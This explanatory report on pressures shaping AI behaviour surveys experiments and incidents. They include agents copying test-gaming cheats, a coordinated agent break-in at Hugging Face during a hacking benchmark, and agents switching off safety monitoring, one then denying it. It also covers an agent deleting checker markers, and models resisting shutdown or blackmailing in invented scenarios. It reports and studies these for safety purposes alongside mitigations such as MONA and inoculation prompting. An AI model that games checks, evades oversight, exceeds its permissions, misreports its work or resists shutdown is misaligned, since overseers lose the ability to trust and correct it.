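| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
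|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

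Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Copying by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents code that passes the faulty test.

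Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. These results came from one programming problem. On the experiment's other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network also contained a planted cheater. How far cheating spreads evidently depends heavily on the task.

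The habit was also short-lived. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a coding problem with a faulty test, so the results can't be used to estimate how often cheating starts in real teams.

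### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and the incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

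OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the instructions clearly required agents to use only the specified flaw and counted any other approach as failure. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the practice programs cannot be beaten that way.

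Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of what followed. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The figures also suggest that models were getting round the rules before July. If at least 30% of the tasks, or about 270, are impossible within the rules, then models had obtained correct answers to at least 70 of them in ways the instructions forbade.

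To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in how the scorer worked and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack.

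The attack did not raise the agents' score. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. They held the strings back because a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the strings. OpenAI describes this as failed metagaming. Metagaming means that a model reasons about how its developers train or test it in order to maximise its reward. The attack might still have raised the score the agents expected.

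Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### Routine instructions and a shelved model

Agents have also exceeded their limits in ordinary coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. One agent was told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. During a later repair, it treated this instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent was moving a program and removed its safety monitoring to match the example it was working from, then told the user that it had not done so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

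OpenAI suggested that its agents may have disabled their safety monitors through "benign" over-persistence, meaning that they pursued their assignments too hard without aiming to escape oversight. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not yet determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

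Just before these cases, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing The Wall Street Journal).

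This is a better outcome than in April 2025, when OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Still, a model can pass a company's release tests and misbehave once it is deployed. The agent that removed its monitoring in October and denied doing so was running on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September.

### Training, instructions or test conditions?

OpenAI has some evidence that training taught its models to cheat for high scores. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack, agents increasingly tried to find hidden files or the code that would grade them, and training then reinforced this behaviour. In one task, an agent asked to recreate a software package copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites research by Taylor and colleagues in which training on low-stakes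 hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. Rewarded shortcuts could therefore plausibly have led to the more serious conduct in July. OpenAI says only that they "may have contributed", and its account includes no comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

Seeking a high score for themselves does not explain why some of the agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training models to work together on shared tasks. The agents may have learned to persist and to help one another, as well as to seek high scores.

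Ambiguous instructions poorly explain what happened in July, since the rules were clear and agents wrote that they were breaking them. They better explain the October case of the silenced alerts, because an agent could honestly misread an order not to send messages. They don't explain why the other agent denied removing the monitor, though it may have misreported its work without meaning to deceive. In Vaid's experiments, a clear rule was not enough to prevent cheating when another sentence described what the check would accept. When the record included a note acknowledging the test's mistake, GPT-4.1 copied the cheat 44% of the time, down from 86%, but GPT-5.6 Luna still copied it 81% of the time, down from 95%.

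Test conditions also matter. ExploitGym gave agents impossible tasks and long budgets, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure on the same benchmark, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But the October cases happened during ordinary work, and The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so one badly designed test can't be the whole explanation.

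Vaid's results suggest that conditions and training both have large effects on cheating. With its weights unchanged, one model went from cheating rarely to cheating almost every time when the record it was given changed. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when given the same kind of record, and its different training is a likely reason.

Even a hundredfold reduction in the failure rate may not be enough for a widely used product. If one run in 100 went wrong in testing, one in 10,000 would still go wrong in normal use, and a service handling a million such tasks a day would fail on 100 of them.

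## Do these pressures lead AI systems to improve or protect themselves?

An agent that breaks rules to pass one task might also rewrite its own code or resist shutdown, if that would raise its later scores. So far, agents have improved themselves mainly because people built them to do so, and most of the models that avoided shutdown in tests complied once they had clear instructions. User objections can also make a product hard to withdraw, even if it does nothing to protect itself.

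### Why different goals might call for the same means

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. This idea later became known as instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can call for the same means.

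In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. A faster algorithm or more computing power would help it in every later game. Being unplugged would stop it from winning any more games, so it would try to prevent that. The robot needs only a goal and the ability to foresee how its actions affect that goal, not a fear of death. Omohundro doubted that barriers would stop such a system from modifying itself, because it would treat them as problems to solve.

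The argument depends on the system's horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its tasks and can spend ten task slots improving itself to reach 60%. Over 100 tasks, it would succeed at 54 (0.6 × 90) instead of 50. The improvement breaks even at 60 tasks, where either choice yields 30 successes. If the developer scores each task alone, it never pays, because the agent gives up the current task and gets no credit for doing better on later ones. In general, spending k slots to raise the success rate from p to q pays over n tasks when

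n > k·q / (q − p)

Similar arithmetic applies to avoiding shutdown. If the developer plans to shut down the original agent after 40 of its 100 tasks, the agent would lose 30 expected successes. Giving up one task would lose it only half an expected success, so it would raise its expected total by giving up a task for a 2% chance of preventing the shutdown. An agent scored on each task separately would gain nothing from this trade.

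Training that scores a single reply or task gives a system little incentive of this kind. But selecting versions by their longer-run results can reveal such an incentive, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests.

### A fork with four destinations

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and always acts optimally for its reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. They asked which actions would be optimal under most reward functions.

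For example, suppose an agent at a fork can go left and be permanently shut off, or go right into a corridor that leads to three rooms, any of which it can stay in. The off state and the three rooms each have a different reward, only the long-run average reward counts, and the corridor itself is worth little. The agent should therefore go wherever the reward is highest. Whatever the four rewards are, there are 24 ways to assign them. Only 6 of these put the highest reward on the off state, and the other 18 make it best to avoid shutdown.

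Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. When staying on gives an agent access to more possible long-run outcomes than shutting down does, an agent that maximises its average reward does best to avoid shutdown under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring. In their example of a fork, the bias disappears if the agent looks only one step ahead and the rewards are random, because the next state on either side is equally likely to be the better one.

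The theorem applies to agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. It also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, although developers try to choose a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much follows for an agent with arbitrary goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that little follows if a superintelligent agent's desires are randomly selected. Given any two options, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. Something can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they might fail. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay it.

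Gallow finds weak biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that allow more choices later. The last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but it doesn't always favour survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Most of its possible plans start with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

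The two analyses differ partly because Turner and colleagues' agents care only about the states they reach, while Gallow's can also care about what they do to get there. One of Gallow's agents might prefer to keep calculating digits of π rather than stop to defend itself. Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

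Critics object to Gallow's assumption that AI systems get their goals at random. In an online discussion, Gallow asked them which probabilities they would use instead. For deployed systems, the question has a partial answer, because companies train and select them for messages, return visits and finished tasks. A system gets none of these after shutdown, so its incentive to stay on doesn't depend on what most conceivable goals would favour. But the incentive exists only if the system's time horizon is long enough, and other parts of the score may outweigh it.

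In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent can have several goals, one of which may be respecting people's wishes. It could then prefer to keep working in general but stop when asked, just as a dog will drop something unpleasant on command even though it wants to eat it. A request to shut down also gives the agent a reason to think continuing would do harm. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose theorem Thorstad criticises, thinks it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to tampering with its shutdown button. Neither argument can show how current models behave.

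### Agents that rewrite their own code

The best-known self-modifying agent is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built from a simple coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language model never changes, but the agent can edit the program around it, including its tools and working methods. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. This agent reads the logs of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system scores the resulting agent and archives it if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than the agent it came from.

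After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software repair tasks, up from 20% at the start. The changes also helped on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the best agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the original agent solved 19%. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every change instead, progress soon tapered off, so self-modification contributed to the gains.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes some agents that pretended to use tools. One agent wrote a fake log of tests passing when no tests had run, and later took the log as evidence that its code worked. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with a separate run that rewarded agents for not inventing tool use. The program recorded each real tool call with special markers. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker counted this as a faked tool call.

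Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 with genuine improvements. Agent 114 got a perfect score by removing the markers, which its instructions had told it not to change. The checker then had nothing to detect, but the underlying problem remained. Agent 114 may have removed the markers without aiming to fool anyone, since the checking code was hidden from the agents and it described the change in a code comment as a switch to a "structured format". Selection favours the change either way, because high-scoring agents are more likely to become parents. Still, gaming was more common when agents could see the checking code, which suggests that some responded to it.

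*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that this is worse than cheating on a single task, because later agents inherit the modified program and the damage can build up. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), an agent that can also revise how the system accepts changes could weaken the checks on every later change.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to decide what to improve next. Its successors, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), can rewrite that procedure too. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and ways to track their performance. Procedures they developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped produce better agents for grading Olympiad mathematics. The researchers say they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement.

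*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the productivity of its line of descendants rather than by its own results. This makes selection longer-term, since an agent that does poorly now can survive if its descendants do well.

Self-modification does not always make cheating worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents selected by a numerical grade and measured reward hacking on a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics chips. The original agent hacked 55% of the time, a descendant 39% and a later one 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. These results come from only one lineage and don't identify which changes reduced the hacking.

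### Improvement that nobody ordered

In all of these experiments, people told the systems to improve themselves and built the loop that kept the results. The same is true of Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Removing the markers broke an instruction, but it happened during rewriting that the researchers had requested.

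An example of unasked self-improvement would be an agent that is assigned to repair a web page and edits its own standing instructions to do better on future jobs. The closest cases described so far are the models that reused a cheating method from memory in later games of Wordle, and the OpenAI agents that in July 2026 pooled what they had learned about their scorer. These systems gained abilities that nobody had asked for, though they used them on the games or tests they had been given.

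Researchers could test whether agents improve themselves for the long-run benefits by giving them ordinary work, access to their own instructions and different numbers of tasks to complete. Suppose improving the instructions took the place of ten tasks and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%. An agent that weighed the long-run benefits would make the improvement when it had 100 tasks ahead but not when it had 20. An agent that did so equally often in both cases would probably be tinkering out of habit.

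### Do models resist shutdown?

In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a leading model could take an extreme step to avoid shutdown, but in an invented situation that supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail. The experiment provides little evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use.

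Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment so far. The models solved maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

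Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then clarified the request further for three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more in that case. Confusion about conflicting instructions, or persistence at the assigned task, fits the results better.

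Thorstad concludes that the evidence falls far short of showing that future systems would resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. None of the tasks involved serious harm, and most of the resistance came from one model. But an agent that keeps working when someone tries to stop it can be dangerous even if it has no aim of surviving, because that person may not have given it a carefully worded shutdown instruction in advance. The three models that resisted most all date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

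### When users object instead

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, many users wanted the older model back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that people using the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute therapist, and its successors as cold and robotic. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026, the company announced that it would end developers' API access to the model that February.

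Attachment was only one reason for the backlash. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 of them (27%). Other people complained that OpenAI had disrupted their work without notice or taken away a choice they had paid for. Comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) show the same mixture. One Japanese user who had cried all morning missed a "friend of my heart", while an English-speaking user said the new model struggled with reasoning.

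MiniMax's long-term users had also objected when a character's voice suddenly changed, so some of the protest might have followed the removal of any familiar model, even a reserved one.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Users who become attached to the model give the company a reason to keep it, even if the model doesn't know about the withdrawal or intend anything.

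This would amount to selection for attachment if versions that create more attachment stay in service longer because of it, and later versions inherit the qualities that create it. Suppose a company releases equal numbers of warm and plain versions, but protests keep the warm ones in service for 18 months while the plain ones last 12. At any time, 60% of the versions in service will be warm. If the company then makes 60% of its new releases warm to match, the warm share in service will rise to about 69% in the next generation. Without this inheritance, the company will keep releasing equal numbers and the share will stay at 60%.

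GPT-4o provides some evidence of the first step, since OpenAI brought it back in response to users' objections. The evidence that later models inherited the qualities that had made people attached to it is weaker. The reported "Code Orange" over GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI had a commercial reason to restore some of GPT-4o's appeal, but it doesn't show that OpenAI copied those qualities. GPT-4o's retirement suggests that protests can delay a withdrawal without preventing it.

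To establish selection, researchers would need records of many withdrawal decisions at several companies, with users' attachment measured before each decision. They would have to check whether versions with more attached users stayed available longer than versions that were equally capable, popular, profitable and embedded in people's work. They would also need to know whether developers used the surviving versions' conversations, ratings or style to train the next ones. The case for selection would be weak if companies retired versions on a fixed schedule regardless of protests, or if attachment made no difference once usage was taken into account.

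Testing whether a model had learned to use this route would take a different experiment. Researchers could tell some copies of a model that the company planned to withdraw it, tell others that it would stay available, and compare how often each group encouraged users to become attached or to protest.

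## Which design changes weaken these pressures?

The best evidence supports narrow changes. Removing loopholes from training tasks stops agents from learning to exploit them, and adding measures of quality to a feed's ranking can reduce clickbait and misinformation without losing users in the long run. There is much less evidence that changing how a company trains a chatbot would make its users less dependent on it. A later stage of development can also undo an earlier fix. For example, a company might stop rewarding flattery in training but then choose between models by how often people return, which could favour the more flattering model.

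### Asking people instead of counting clicks

A platform can ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and use the predictions in its ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues drew on already used such surveys. Most platforms also score the quality of a post directly, using paid raters or software that detects problems such as clickbait.

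Quality scores can help a company as well as its users, but the benefit takes time to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality scores from some users' feeds. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, an A/B test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured the worse feed.

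There is less public evidence on surveys. In a 15-day test at Facebook, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for such a correlation. One platform's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on the wording, so a company can try different questions until the answers support a change it already wanted to make.

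Improving the content people see does not necessarily improve their well-being. Changes to ranking typically move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being. Even when the average effect is this close to zero, the effect on a small group could be larger.

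### Rewarding a chatbot for what happens later

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that every provider of language models should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose it for advice about their lives and keep the ordinary mode for tasks such as coding. They could also choose whether the model acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach who challenges them.

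Of the proposed training signals, the easiest to collect is a score for each reply, based on habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. The hardest requires following up with users and rewarding whole conversations that left them with less regret.

A middle option is to use a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out for the user. Suppose it puts the chance that a user will be glad next month that they had the conversation at 40% at the start, 55% after one reply and 60% after the next. If the reward for each reply is the change in that prediction, the first reply gets 15 points and the second gets 5. The total would still be 20 points if the chatbot took ten replies to get from 40% to 60%, so padding the conversation adds no reward.

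The prediction is another proxy, though, and a chatbot could learn to exploit its errors, as version 12 of Meta's characters exploited errors in its reward model. Anderson and colleagues do not test their proposal. The closest experimental support comes from the *RLHS* study, in which people did better with advice from a model trained on hindsight ratings, although those ratings came from a language model standing in for users.

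Follow-up surveys also raise privacy concerns, and few people may answer them. Anderson and colleagues accept both points and want the surveys to be voluntary and minimal. They point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

### Looking one step ahead

Optimising over a long horizon can reward a system for changing its users, while optimising over a short one can reward clickbait. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes a way to avoid both problems. The system learns to optimise only one step ahead, and an overseer who considers longer-term effects judges each step.

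For an action a in situation s, the two kinds of training maximise different totals:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a later trick unless the first step looks good to the overseer.

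Farquhar and colleagues tested this on an agent that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. In ordinary training, the reward is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for writing thorough tests and 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 for writing trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, the reward is 0.9 for either, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests. In the experiment, the agent with ordinary training got a higher measured score, but the MONA agent's code did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

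In a second experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more sceptically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The software checking for mentions of nationality detected almost none of this.

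The overseer's approval had to be independent of outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model went on to decide the loan, the hidden signals came back. This is a problem for *RLHS*, which shows raters simulated outcomes. RLHS addresses flattery within a single reply, but it could reward multi-step schemes.

A third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's data, that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared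 with about a million for the original agents, so it may have learned too little either to cheat or to succeed.

MONA does not reduce sycophancy within a single reply, because flattery earns its reward immediately. For the same reason, it would not have stopped Meta's chatbot from saying goodbye to get heart reactions. It could help more if companies start training chatbots directly on whether people return the following week, but Farquhar and colleagues did not test that. Even then, a company that chose between MONA-trained models by comparing a month of return visits would again be optimising over a long horizon. Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping to address that kind of selection, but it failed in their most realistic simulation.

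MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could monitor and correct instead. That advice looks optimistic after the break-in at Hugging Face 18 months later. But many of the agents wrote openly about breaking the rules, so closer monitoring might have been enough.

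### Stopping agents from learning to cheat

The simplest way to stop agents from learning a shortcut is to remove it from the training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the language model's developers removed leaked solutions from coding tasks and then had a "hack agent" look for remaining weaknesses. They fixed what it found and repeated the process until the agent could not exploit any task. A more capable model might still find weaknesses the hack agent missed. Developers could also remove impossible tasks, which seem to have driven much of the misconduct in July 2026.

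Developers can limit the damage from loopholes they miss by telling the model during training that exploiting them is acceptable. This method, called inoculation prompting, aims to stop the model from learning that it is the sort of system that cheats against its developers' wishes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time while the training prompt contained such an instruction and hardly ever once the instruction was removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a small model trained entirely on examples of cheating gave more correct solutions and cheated less with this method than without it.

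*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether the method also prevents wider harm. Llama-3.3-70B was trained on 103 programming problems with faulty tests until it cheated nearly every time. It also became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in invented scenarios, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but behaved about as well in those scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat. Training on a version of the problems without the loopholes also avoided the wider harm.

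Jose and Stastny then tried to instil this attitude before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers then approved of cheating, but when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the model that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated attitudes are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change it.

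Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper also cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking, and other work in which sentences resembling the training prompt triggered misaligned behaviour even when they meant the opposite. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the same general problem, that common fixes can hide bad behaviour until some cue in the context triggers it. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that another team tried to replicate the benefit and found none.

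Developers can also train a detector to recognise signs of cheating in a model's internal activity, but the result depends on how they use it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), lowering the reward when the detector found cheating kept cheating near zero in all three training runs. Adding the detector's reading directly to the quantity that training minimises worked at first but usually failed later. By step 720, every detector used in this second way had stopped flagging known examples of cheating, even in runs where the model still cheated little. They would not have warned developers if cheating had resumed.

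Instructions not to cheat have had mixed results. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, such an instruction cut cheating by Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 0.0% cheating rate on a test that tempted it to cheat under conditions like those before the Hugging Face break-in. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of that incident, was not encouraged by the sudden drop from its predecessor's high rate. Such a drop can mean that training fixed the tested behaviour but not related ones. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish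 reliability across settings". In October it disclosed that an agent running on this model had removed its own safety monitoring and denied doing so.

### Release decisions and written rules

After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update. The launch-blocking rule can stop a flattering model that users like, which user testing would not do. It can delay releases and reduce sales, and it works only if someone has measured the problem or the company listens to staff who sense it.

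OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that it now applies such a standard. However, the reported failures were deception and going beyond assigned tasks, so the case doesn't show that flattery or emotional reliance alone would block a release.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's evaluation figures around its launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that the system card did not give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. OpenAI had promised to treat hallucination, among other problems, as blocking.

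In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the model's standing instructions on its website, claude.ai, while it worked on a fix in training. New instructions are quick to write, but these do not protect people who use the model through another company's app.

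OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for how their models should treat users. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and since October 2025 it has also discouraged replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution, asks Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, for example when someone asks for working code and doesn't want to learn how to write it.

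Such rules have an effect only if developers train and test for them. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that it had tested some of its rules extensively, such as those on privacy, but was less confident about others. Anthropic (2026) included evaluations of user well-being and reward hacking in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can use tests like these to check whether a model's replies follow the rules, but they need to follow users to find out whether those users become less reliant on it.

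### Breaks, limits and defaults

OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. A reminder interrupts a habit without taking anything away, and it is easy to add. But a reminder triggered by a long session will not reach someone who makes many short visits. Reminders can also backfire. The short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied promoted videos urging people to go to sleep, and late-night use went up.

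Whether a limit is on by default strongly affects how many people use it. In an internal Meta test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when the numbers were shown by default. When the numbers were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Few people would probably turn on an optional limit in a companion app, and those who most need it may be the least likely to do so.

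Companies can limit companion features. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment without being noticeably more helpful, so making a chatbot less personal should reduce attachment without making it much less useful. But it would also make the product less engaging, and warmth is part of what makes a chatbot useful to someone who wants company. Some companies limit these features by age instead. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, but some may have moved to other chatbots.

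### What manipulation tests measure

DarkBench and HumaneBench, both from 2025, test chatbots for manipulative design and disregard for users' well-being. Their first published scores cover models that companies have since replaced.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 scenarios, such as a user choosing a product or confiding a personal problem. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30 out of 150. The other nine models, including GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower.

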